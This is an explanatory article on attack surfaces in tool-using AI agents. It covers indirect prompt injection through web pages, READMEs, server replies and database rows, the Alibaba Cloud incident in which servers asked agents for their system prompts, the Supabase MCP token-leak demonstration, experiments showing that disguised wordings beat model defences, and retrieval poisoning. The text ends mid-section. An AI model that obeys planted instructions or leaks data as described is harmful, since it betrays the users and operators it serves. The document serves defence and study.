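# Security of multi-step AI agents: how data passed between tools can be read or altered, and what limits the damage

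## How does data move through a multi-step agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, the software runs it, and the model reads the result before picking the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search the web and keep business records up to date. An agent can give a bad answer, as a text-only chatbot can, but it can also send an email, change a database entry or spend money. As it works, it passes data between websites, databases, model providers and other services with different owners.

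Agent security is largely about *handoffs*, the points where data passes from one component to another, such as from a web page to the model or from the model to an email tool. A handoff is also an *interception point* if someone other than the intended parties can read or change the data. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, identify two risks: "rogue actions", in which the agent does something harmful or unintended, and the disclosure of sensitive data. They also note that the autonomy that makes an agent useful increases both risks.

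### The agent loop

The model never touches a website or a database itself. It writes text, and some of that text takes the form of a *tool call*: a structured request, containing a tool's name and its arguments, that software then executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle:

1. The application (the program a company runs around the model) sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool.
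2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and a code showing that it has stopped to wait for results.
3. The application takes the arguments out of each tool call and runs the operation, for instance a database query.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's results.
5. The model either writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or finishes.

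A model's *context* is all the text it receives at a given step. The context grows because the application resends the earlier messages with each request. For example, four tool calls made one after another need five requests to the model. Four of those requests include the result of the first call, and three include the result of the second. Unless the application trims the history, it sends the result of call *k* out of *n* to the model *n* − *k* + 1 times, so a home address that the agent needed only once is sent over the network again with every request until the task ends.

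When a developer turns on Anthropic's web search or web fetching, Anthropic's servers run the tool and normally feed the output to the model before the application receives anything. A developer who wants to inspect each page before the model reads it would have to fetch the pages separately. Wherever a tool runs, the model receives only the tool's description and results, not its code, so it has little basis for detecting a false description.

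### A support agent and its handoffs

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and an employee asks it to tell a customer when her replacement part will arrive. The agent reads the supplier's web page to find the delivery date. It then looks up the customer's record, notes in its memory that the supplier is running late, and emails the customer. *Memory* means information that an agent stores and reloads in later steps or sessions.

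| Handoff | What passes | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to application | The request and an order number | The employee, the shop | The employee, the shop |
| Application to model, at every step | The whole context so far | The shop, the model provider, any intermediary that forwards the traffic | The same parties |
| Model to application | A tool call | The same parties | The model provider or intermediary directly; authors of text in the context indirectly |
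| Supplier's page to context | The page's text; in the other direction, the web address requested | Anyone who can open the page; the supplier also sees the address requested | The supplier, anyone able to edit its site, the maker of the fetching tool |
| Customer database to context | Name, email address, orders, free-text notes | The shop, the database host, the operator of the lookup tool | Shop staff, the database host, the maker of the lookup tool, the customer for fields she fills in |
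| Context to memory, and back in later sessions | The note about the supplier | Whoever runs the store, and any later session that loads the note | Anyone with write access to the store; indirectly, the author of the text behind the note |
| Application to email service to customer | Recipient, subject and message | The email service, the customer and her mail provider | The maker of the email tool, the email service; authors of text in the context indirectly |

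Two of these rows carry less obvious risks. Fetching a page also sends something out, because the requested address goes to the supplier's server and can contain data. The database row mixes private facts with text written by outsiders, since a customer may have typed her own delivery instructions.

Data has *confidentiality* if only parties entitled to it can read it, and *integrity* if nobody can make unauthorised changes to it undetected. For agents, integrity also has to cover behaviour. A supplier is entitled to edit its own web page, but if the new wording causes the agent to redirect the shop's email, the agent no longer does what the employee asked. Chu (2026) uses this wider sense in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and judges integrity to be the main target at every layer of an agent, because the harm usually appears as actions the user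 did not want.

A *trust boundary* separates what a system relies on to behave properly from what it does not, and data that crosses it needs a check. The supplier's page is clearly outside the boundary, but the model is harder to place. The survey *SoK* (2026) counts the model's weights (its learned parameters) among the components on which security depends, but treats its output as untrusted code that software must validate before execution. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, puts the whole model outside the boundary. That seems simpler for a designer, because a check on the tool call then works the same way whether a bad call results from text on a web page or from tampering with the weights. On either view, there is a boundary between the tool call and the software that executes it.

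### What encryption leaves open

Connections like those in the table normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". According to Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the 2026 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, only the two endpoints should be able to see the data, and no attacker should be able to modify it without detection. Both properties should hold even if an attacker controls the entire network between the endpoints.

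TLS protects data only between the endpoints of a connection. The supplier's web server is one endpoint, so TLS delivers its page unchanged, including any instructions meant for the agent. The email service is also an endpoint and reads the messages it handles. So is an API router, a service that forwards requests between an agent and model providers. As Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router ends the application's encrypted session and opens another to the provider, so it holds the prompts, tool calls and results in plain text. The router's operator can therefore read all of them even when both connections are secure.

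### One context, many authors

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) writes an agent's context as

x = S ∥ M ∥ T

where ∥ means joining end to end. S is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. M is the set of records loaded from memory, and T is the output of tools. An attacker cannot alter S but can write some of M and influence some of T. In the shop's case the employee's request belongs in the sequence too. By the time the support agent writes its email, the shop's rules, the supplier's page and the customer's record all sit in one run of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

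Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects data, and the database runs it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine never interprets data as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection and that a complete fix may never come. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as data, or train the model to favour instructions over data, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction.

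His claim that the model makes no distinction at all internally is probably a little too strong. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* shows that a simple linear classifier can recover markers of a text's source from the model's internal activations, so the model does retain information about who wrote what. But nothing compels the model to act on that information. The tested models made the tool call under some prompts and policies and withheld it under others, and the experiments don't establish whether the source markers influenced the choice.

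This mixing makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Chu describes the failure as an inverted ranking of authority. Developers should come first, then operators, then users, with the outside environment last, but most agents treat whatever a tool returns as authoritative. Chu's survey of 116 papers attributes all its tool-level attacks to that inversion, though Chu alone classified them. Díaz and colleagues warn that memory can also carry an attack into later tasks, because an agent may summarise a malicious document into a "fact", store it, and use it in an unrelated task.

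### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer system. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

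The compiler used its own permission to write to that file on behalf of a user who had no right to do so. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the system and the user, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only the user's capability, which would not open the billing file.

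The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop lets it read customer records and send email, which the supplier has no right to do. If wording on the supplier's page determines whose record the agent opens or where the email goes, the supplier is using the shop's authority. Engineers could fix the compiler by making it state whose authority it was using, but a language model decides what to do from text that mixes everyone's words. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied literally, the support agent could not open a customer record after reading the supplier's page. This would be safe, but the agent could not do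 its job in a single run.

A correctly formatted tool call may still do something the shop doesn't want. For example, software can confirm that an email address has the right format without checking whether the shop wants to write to it. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three restrict which tools the model can use, but none of them, by default, checks the specific values in a tool call against a policy before executing it. Developers can add such a check, but an agent that relies on the defaults is a confused deputy, meaning a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions.

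### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three through the customer record, the supplier's page and the email tool. An instruction on the page could make the model fetch records and email them to an outsider. Sending private data to someone not entitled to it is called *exfiltration*.

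In theory, removing any one ingredient breaks the attack. Outside communication is hard to remove completely, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. If the shop removed the email tool, the page-fetching tool could still reach the outside world. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the specific route by which data could leave.

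The trifecta tests for the risk of data theft, but an agent can also do damage without sending data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last property to any ability to "change state or communicate externally", which includes deleting an order or issuing a refund. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The shop's task needs both the page and the record, so the email is the natural step to supervise. An employee could approve each draft, or the software could restrict the recipients.

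Meta concedes that people sometimes approve warnings without reading them. Memory is another gap, because the rule counts properties per session. A new session starts with a fresh context, but the support agent's saved note may carry the supplier's wording into it, so a session can contain text from a web page without ever opening one.

### Tools from many suppliers

Willison was particularly worried about users who combine tools from different sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, makes this easy. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In its 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency describes MCP as the de facto standard and says its security model has not kept pace with its spread.

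The Model Context Protocol divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent, and it creates a separate client for each server. Each server offers tools or data. For example, the shop's customer lookup and its email tool might be two servers from two companies. According to the protocol's official documentation, the host keeps the full conversation, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another.

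That limits what each server receives over its own connection. But the host gathers all the servers' tool descriptions and results into one context for the model, which may copy something from one server's result into a call to another. The NSA also points to the protocol's own statement that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so separation between servers depends on whoever builds the host.

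### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker who writes content that the agent reads controls that text but none of the software. In the example, this attacker is the supplier or anyone who can edit the supplier's site. The attacker can act only by influencing what the model writes next, and cannot see the customer's record unless the agent sends it out. Most research on prompt injection assumes this kind of attacker.

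The supplier of a tool has more access than someone who only writes malicious content. The maker of the email tool writes a description that the model reads, receives the arguments of every call, and decides what the tool returns. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) treats this supply-chain attacker separately because a tampered plugin may also run its own code on the user's system.

The operator of a service on the path, such as an API router, can read the context as it passes or replace the model's tool call with a different one, without needing any influence over the model. Some companies hold two of these positions at once. For example, an email provider that publishes its own tool for agents both supplies the tool and operates the service that carries the message.

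Published defences usually address some of these attackers and assume the others are absent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence against injected instructions, assumes that content reaches the agent without tampering on the network. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which protects coding agents, covers malicious tools as well as malicious text, but assumes that nobody can read or alter requests to the model provider. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, defend against the router's operator but set aside the case in which the model itself produces a malicious call. These assumptions are reasonable for isolating a research problem, but a shop whose agent reads suppliers' pages and reaches its model through a router faces both kinds of attacker, and a good result against one doesn't show that the shop is protected from the other.

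## How can a web page give an agent instructions?

An attacker who can only edit a web page can still influence an agent's tool calls, because the page's text enters the model's context. Greshake and colleagues described this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in 2023. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Greshake and colleagues studied browsing agents in sandboxes, closed environments with little access to anything else, and found that instructions hidden in a page or document could take over the whole conversation. Many agents now run commands on the user's computer, open files and connect to outside servers, so the same attack can do much more harm.

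### Why a model follows text it retrieves

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and many useful instructions are in documents. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the project's README, a file that usually explains how to install the software. The agent can't do the task if it ignores those steps, but a stranger wrote them, and an agent that follows them all will also follow any that an attacker has added. Kao and colleagues call this the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". They argue that it results from how instruction-following models work and isn't a bug that a vendor can fix.

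One study added instructions to 500 real README files that would send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker. The instructions varied in phrasing, technical level, and whether they were in the README or in a document it linked to. On a commercial agent that operates a computer, up to 85% of attacks got the data out, though that was the highest rate across the conditions and many attacks did worse. The agent followed links without asking, and the position of the instruction within the file made little difference. Models from four families also complied in a simulation. Human readers would not have been much of a safeguard, since none of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions.

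The software around the model rebuilds its context before every request. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes attacks in which this step relabels a tool's output as a message from the user or the developer, so the model receives the attacker's text under a label it has learned to obey.

### Changing the tool calls, or the values in them

One can write an agent's run as a sequence of tool calls

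(t₁, a₁), (t₂, a₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ)

where *t* is a tool and *a* is the set of arguments passed to it. For the shop's support agent the sequence should be: fetch the supplier's page, look up the customer, save a note, send an email. Planted text can hijack the choice of tools, for example by making the agent look up every customer or send an extra email. It can also leave the sequence alone and corrupt an argument, so that the agent makes the same four calls but writes to the wrong person.

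If the shop's software enforced the order of the four calls, it would prevent the extra lookups and the extra email. It would still let the misdirected email through, because the sequence of tools is what the shop expected. Mellafe Zuvic found this gap in the default behaviour of common toolkits. Some research defences try to stop both extra calls and misdirected ones. Han's survey includes DRIFT, which constrains the flow of calls as well as the data in them, and SIEVE, which tracks where each argument came from.

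Corrupting a value may not require an instruction. If the supplier's page gives a false delivery date, the agent will copy it into the email. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would do the same, because the date is data. The shop could catch the error only by checking the date against another source. Studies of prompt injection don't count such cases, so the shop would still be exposed to them even if the studies found that no attacks succeeded.

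### The Alibaba Cloud case

Agents also receive text from the web that is not part of a page, such as servers' replies to commands. On 1 December 2026 a developer reported on V2EX, a Chinese forum, that Alibaba Cloud's servers had sent his AI agent instructions in place of error messages. The agent had been using the company's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services through typed commands, for about an hour without trouble. Then calls to the compute, database, billing and identity services began to fail, although one route to file storage kept working. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the failed calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

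The text claimed to come from a proxy that needed to verify the client, and it told the agent to send back:

- the computer's login name and the email address that the developer used for code changes
- its public IP address and, for a cloud machine, the provider, region and instance
- which agent and which model were running, to be looked up in the computer's environment variables and settings files
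- where the project's code was stored online
- what the agent had been asked to do, under which instructions and limits, and with which tools

Cornelißen points out in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) that the last item amounts to the agent's system prompt. The message combined a threat to reject the agent with a promise that later requests would go through if it complied. None of the information was related to the developer's queries. He sent nothing and never contacted the return address. No evidence has emerged that any other agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

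To trace the text, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, which proves that a server belongs to a domain. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and his Mac had no extra certificates that would have let an intermediary rewrite the traffic, so tampering on the network is unlikely. A tampered copy of the command-line tool is also unlikely, because the separate program received the same text. The text appeared only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string, and small changes to the string produced ordinary errors. Cornelißen adds that the text came back even when the request contained no access key. These checks suggest that the service itself sent the text, but they all come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

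On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed through a customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that the prompts were its own. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment in which the task was running. The company described this as a way to tell suspicious automation from ordinary use, and said it would use the information only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that "countermeasure information will no longer ...".

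This explanation doesn't fit all the observations. If a high rate of requests was the trigger, a single request with the right identifying string should not have been enough, but it was. The hour of heavy use may have caused the developer's account or address to be flagged, which would explain why one request was enough, but nobody has confirmed this. The company has not issued a security notice or confirmed that the change is complete. About 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail, James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text. His AI testing tool had received it from a website in a private bug bounty programme (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws). Cornelißen reports that any connection is unconfirmed.

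The secure connection worked as designed, delivering the company's text unaltered and giving good grounds to believe that the company had sent it. But whether the agent should act on the text depends on what the developer had asked for, which was information about his cloud services. Restricting the agent to Alibaba Cloud's domain would not have helped, since the return address was on that domain. Cornelißen proposes that an agent's software should permit file reads and outgoing connections only when the user's task calls for them, never because a tool's output contains a request for them. That rule would have worked here because the request was clearly unrelated to the task. It is harder to apply to a README, where the user's task is to follow the document's instructions.

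### How common planted instructions are

Two scans by Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for agents, give a partial idea of how often websites try this. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million web responses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. HTTP headers are the technical information that a server sends along with a page. She found 7,959 sites whose headers contained text aimed at AI agents, and 30 injection attempts among them. The company also scanned llms.txt files, which sites can use to offer guidance to language models. It read these files from 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two.

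These numbers are very low, but neither scan covered the visible or hidden text of ordinary pages, where an attacker would more naturally put instructions. Many agents probably never see a page's headers. The Alibaba Cloud case also suggests that any scan of this type can miss some prompts. Its servers returned the prompt only to clients with a particular identifying string, so an archive's crawler, which identifies itself differently, would have recorded an ordinary error.

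A count across the whole web is also a poor measure of the risk of a targeted attack. Someone who wants the shop's customer records would only need to plant text on one page that the support agent reads every day, rather than on thousands of random sites.

### How much depends on the wording

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tested whether a model that resists an obvious attack also resists the same attack in other words. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page, and put in its context a fake secret and a policy against sending the secret anywhere except to one trusted server. The agent took a single step, either finishing or posting data to a web address. Its tools only recorded what the model wrote, so nothing left the machine. For each attack, the researchers ran the agent on a clean page and a poisoned one. They counted the attack as successful only if the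 secret leaked in the poisoned run but not in the clean one, to exclude leaks that would have happened anyway.

The study first tested ten classes of openly worded attack, with 20 trials of each. The small open model llama3.1:8b leaked the secret in 19.5% of trials, gpt-4o-mini in 10.0%, and the stronger gpt-4o in none of its 200. One of the ten classes was then rewritten so that the leak looked like a routine part of handling the page, or so that the attacker's server looked like the trusted one. The most effective of these pages made gpt-4o leak the secret in all 20 trials. Across the eight versions, including the original, the average leak rate was 40.0% for gpt-4o and 62.5% for gpt-4o-mini. Five of the six models in the study showed the same gap between the openly worded attacks and this set, but different pages worked on different models. One page that always worked on gpt-4o never worked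 on gpt-4o-mini.

To test whether the rewritten pages worked by talking the model out of its confidentiality policy, Rahman and Kim deleted the policy and ran the attacks again. The success rate rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, less than the difference between two runs of the same configuration (31.9% and 40.0%). The openly worded attacks still failed every time. So the policy had done little to protect the secret. The model ignored text that looked like an attack but followed text that looked like part of its job. Kao and colleagues found much the same failure with README files.

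An attacker can also try more than once. Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of the successful pages five times, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. The chance that at least one wording would succeed rose to 82% with two randomly chosen wordings and 96% with three. Inventing a new approach was much harder. They wrote 13 pages around new ideas, and none succeeded in a total of 130 trials. The hard part of an attack is therefore finding a page that works, and once such a page circulates, others can easily adapt it.

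These percentages cover only the particular wordings that two researchers wrote, tested on an agent that takes a single step. gpt-4o also dates from 2024, so the same pages may well fail against newer models. I expect the gap between obvious and disguised attacks to last longer than the specific numbers, because the model's response to a request depends on how the request looks.

### Training a model to resist

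Developers have tried to teach models to distinguish instructions from data. Han describes two well-known methods. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to rank its sources, with the system first, then the user, then outside data, and to give less weight to instructions from lower-ranked sources. StruQ puts the prompt and the data into two channels, separated by reserved tokens, and trains the model to follow only the prompt. SecAlign, published in 2025, trains the model on inputs that contain an injection, so that it learns to prefer a response that follows the user's instructions over one that follows the injected instructions.

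Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on a tool-using agent, and 32.5% of the disguised attacks still succeeded. They had included a positive control, a test that the defence ought to pass, so a faulty installation is an unlikely explanation. They also tried several other measures against the disguised attacks:

| Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Policy against disclosing the secret | 31.9% |
| No policy | 38.1% |
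| Policy against disclosing it "in any form" | 0% |
| Policy that lists forbidden behaviours, without that general clause | 48.8% |
| Untrusted text in a separate channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | 32.5% |
| Filter on outgoing data, against an encoding it was not built for | 100% |
| Secret withheld from the component that reads the page | 0% |
| Outgoing data only to approved destinations | 0% |

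Identical runs varied so much that the figures between 31.9% and 38.8% are too close to rank. Adding a few words to the policy brought the rate down to zero, so gpt-4o could protect the secret when its policy clearly covered the instruction on the page. But a policy with a long list of forbidden behaviours and no general clause did no better than the simple one, and Rahman and Kim expect attackers and policy writers to compete over wording. The last two measures in the table don't require the model to recognise anything, but they have drawbacks too. As the Alibaba Cloud case shows, a list of approved destinations doesn't protect against a destination that is on the list.

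### Labels and filters

A developer who can't retrain the model can label the text it receives. A method called Spotlighting marks untrusted content so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Han tested a variant in which the agent's software labels everything that arrives through a given channel, such as a tool or the memory, with its source and how far to trust it. The labels made the models much better at recognizing malicious content.

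Labels don't always work, however. Cornelißen mentions that ARTEX, a security testing framework, explicitly marked tool output as untrusted, but its model still carried out an injected command. The separate channel in Rahman and Kim's experiment didn't help much either. The results may differ because Han's attacks tried to get the agent to install a program that would take further orders. A model that has seen a warning label may recognise that as suspicious, but it is less likely to notice a request that seems routine.

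Filters inspect the text separately, before the model acts on it. Two studies seem to disagree about how well they work. Rahman and Kim used a dedicated detector to check each page for injections, and it caught every disguised attack without a false alarm. Kao and colleagues tested 12 filters based on rules and six based on language models, and none detected attacks reliably at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different kinds of text. An instruction to send data somewhere stands out on a page that the agent is only supposed to summarise. Installation guides are full of commands to download, run and upload things, so a filter has to pick out the one that an attacker wrote.

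False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one file in 57,000 contains hostile text, the rate found in the llms.txt files, and a filter catches every attack but wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. It would raise about 57 false alarms for each real attack. Someone reviewing them all will soon stop reading carefully. If the filter instead discards whatever it flags, the agent loses material it may need.

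Success rates don't reveal which of these layers did the work. Rahman and Kim tried their attack on the ChatGPT product as well, and it leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although gpt-4o, when they reached it directly through OpenAI's programming interface, had leaked the secret up to 100% of the time. The product's model may have recognised the attack, or other software may have blocked it, and an outsider can't tell which. Han proposes recording the traffic between agent and model and sorting each attack into one of four outcomes:

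- The model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task.
- The model starts to comply and then stops by itself.
- The model complies fully, but the agent's software blocks the action.
- The attack succeeds.

An ordinary success rate counts only the last outcome, so it hides differences among the other three that matter to a developer. If the software blocks most attacks, the model is still following the attacker's instructions, and replacing or misconfiguring that software would expose the agent. Han applied the scheme to 1,000 cases, covering three agents and five models. The attacks were designed to produce a spread of outcomes, so the results demonstrate the method and are not a ranking of products.

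### Attackers who adapt

Companies often harden an agent by red teaming, which means attacking their own system to find its weaknesses. They run automated tools that generate injections, keep the ones that work, and retrain the model on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that more successful attacks do not always make better training material.

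The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Against the most effective of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other failed on 11 (27.5%). A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the worse result in three of the four setups they tried.

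Their explanation is that when a tool finds a trick that works, it applies the trick to one task after another. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, so trivial changes to the text can satisfy them. Retraining then exposes the model to thousands of versions of a few tricks, and it learns little about the rest. So when a vendor reports testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks, the number of distinct techniques would be more informative than the total.

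The researchers built a system called PIPETTE to correct this. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This check addresses a common side effect of hardening, in which the agent learns to abandon the user's task whenever it meets something suspicious. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86%.

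Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times did better, breaking up to 10% of the 40 tasks used in the earlier test. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already broken all of them on the unprotected model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attack written before the defence existed is a weak test of it, because a real attacker can often obtain the same agent and practise on it in private.

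### Small chances and many pages

Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each hostile page has a chance *p* of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success over *n* pages is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most individual agents will never read 200 hostile pages, but a company running agents for thousands of customers may well reach that number.

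Tests of ordinary size can't rule out such a rate. Rahman and Kim report 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method. When a test records no successes in *n* trials, the upper limit of that interval is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. The limit is 1.9% for the 200 openly worded attacks that gpt-4o resisted and 7.4% for ChatGPT's 48 trials. If attempts are independent and 1.9% of them succeed, the earlier formula gives about a 98% chance of at least one success over 200 pages, so a model that resisted all 200 attacks in a test could still be almost certain to fail at least once in the next 200.

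Real attempts are not independent, because attackers copy one another and a model tends to respond to the same text in the same way. Suppose a trick either always works on a model or never does, and 1% of tricks work. If all 200 pages use the same trick, the chance of at least one success is 1%. If they use ten tricks, with 20 pages each, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The expected number of hijackings is two in every case, so copying makes an incident less likely but much larger when it happens. If all the pages use one trick and it works, the agent is hijacked on all 200, and so is every other agent that runs on the same model and reads them.

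The risk is higher when attackers learn from their failures. The 1% is an average over pages that people wrote without knowing how this agent would react. An attacker who first tests wordings on a copy of the agent will publish only one that works, and that page's chance of success may be close to 100% on the first visit.

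## What does a database step expose?

After reading the supplier's page, the support agent looks up the customer in the shop's database. The agent may read records that the employee has no right to see. The records may also contain instructions. Customers write some of what the shop stores, such as delivery notes and support messages, so not every row is trustworthy even though the shop runs the database.

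Excess access usually comes from the way the agent logs in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six agents that analyse company data and describe a common arrangement in which every request goes through one shared account. That account can read far more than most of the agent's users are allowed to. Because all requests reach the database from the same account, it can't apply each person's limits, so an employee can ask the agent for a table that their own account can't open and get it.

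### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 a team at General Analysis combined the two risks in a demonstration on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers. Supabase publishes an MCP server that lets an agent query those databases. In the scenario, a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that the people and software involved had very different permissions. Customers could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected with a role that could run any query on any table and bypassed *row-level security*, the database's rules about which rows each user may see.

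One customer's message contained instructions to copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket. An agent that read the message and followed the instructions would publish the tokens where the customer could see them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, noted that the Supabase MCP server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The tokens would leak through an ordinary database write, so a company that monitored only its email and web traffic would miss the leak.

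When Willison wrote, Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode and limiting the server to one project. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), lists both, along with settings that turn off groups of tools. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data. It also said that no leak from a customer's database through MCP had been reported and that row-level security remained fully enforced. However, row-level security did not restrict the agent in this case, because the agent's role was exempt from it.

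Much of the protection is still optional. Supabase's current documentation describes read-only mode as a setting the developer adds, and every group of tools except file storage is on by default. A developer who leaves out the project setting gives the server access to every project in the account, according to Supabase's notes on the server's code. Read-only mode would have blocked the write in the demonstration, but the agent could still have read the tokens and sent them out through another tool if it had one.

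### When the model writes the query

Parameterised queries stop classic SQL injection because a programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves slots for values. Many agents instead let the model write the whole query, so that employees can ask questions no programmer foresaw. A hijacked model can then write a valid query for the wrong data, and putting its values in slots does not prevent this. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, still lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure, but they help only where a programmer writes the command.

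In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built chatbots with the LangChain toolkit and found that an attacker could change records or copy out a table of users just by asking in plain English. They then added prohibitions to the prompt and got around them in all 30 runs of each attack. A planted record also changed the chatbot's answers to other users, in every run with a simple chatbot and in 60% of runs with one that could make several queries.

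Those models dated from 2023, but the weakness persists. Wang and colleagues planted SQL in stored fields and ran the same agent framework, DB-GPT, with four newer models. The attack succeeded in 44% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48% with GPT-5.2, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each figure comes from only 25 tests, so the ranking is unreliable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. A better model doesn't change how that component handles the output.

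Developers might try telling the model what its user may see. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested this on 21,502 cases across 53 databases. They write the permissions of a role *r* as a set Π_r of triples, each naming a table, a column and an operation such as reading or updating. If Perm(Y) is the set of triples that a query Y requires, the role may run the query only when

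Perm(Y) ⊆ Π_r

The models received Π_r in their prompts, but many still wrote queries that broke it. Sometimes a model followed the rules in its reasoning and then wrote a forbidden query. Further training and worked examples helped only a little. Software can block some of these queries as the model writes them, as *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) does for single queries in a limited part of SQL. But Fei and colleagues want the final check to stay in the database, where the condition above is a simple test that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

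### Poisoned documents

Many agents also search a store of documents, such as manuals and company policies. Software typically splits the documents into passages, represents each passage as a list of numbers, and retrieves those closest to the question. PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, added passages written to match a chosen question and support a false answer. The attack works only if the agent both finds the passage and believes it:

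P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

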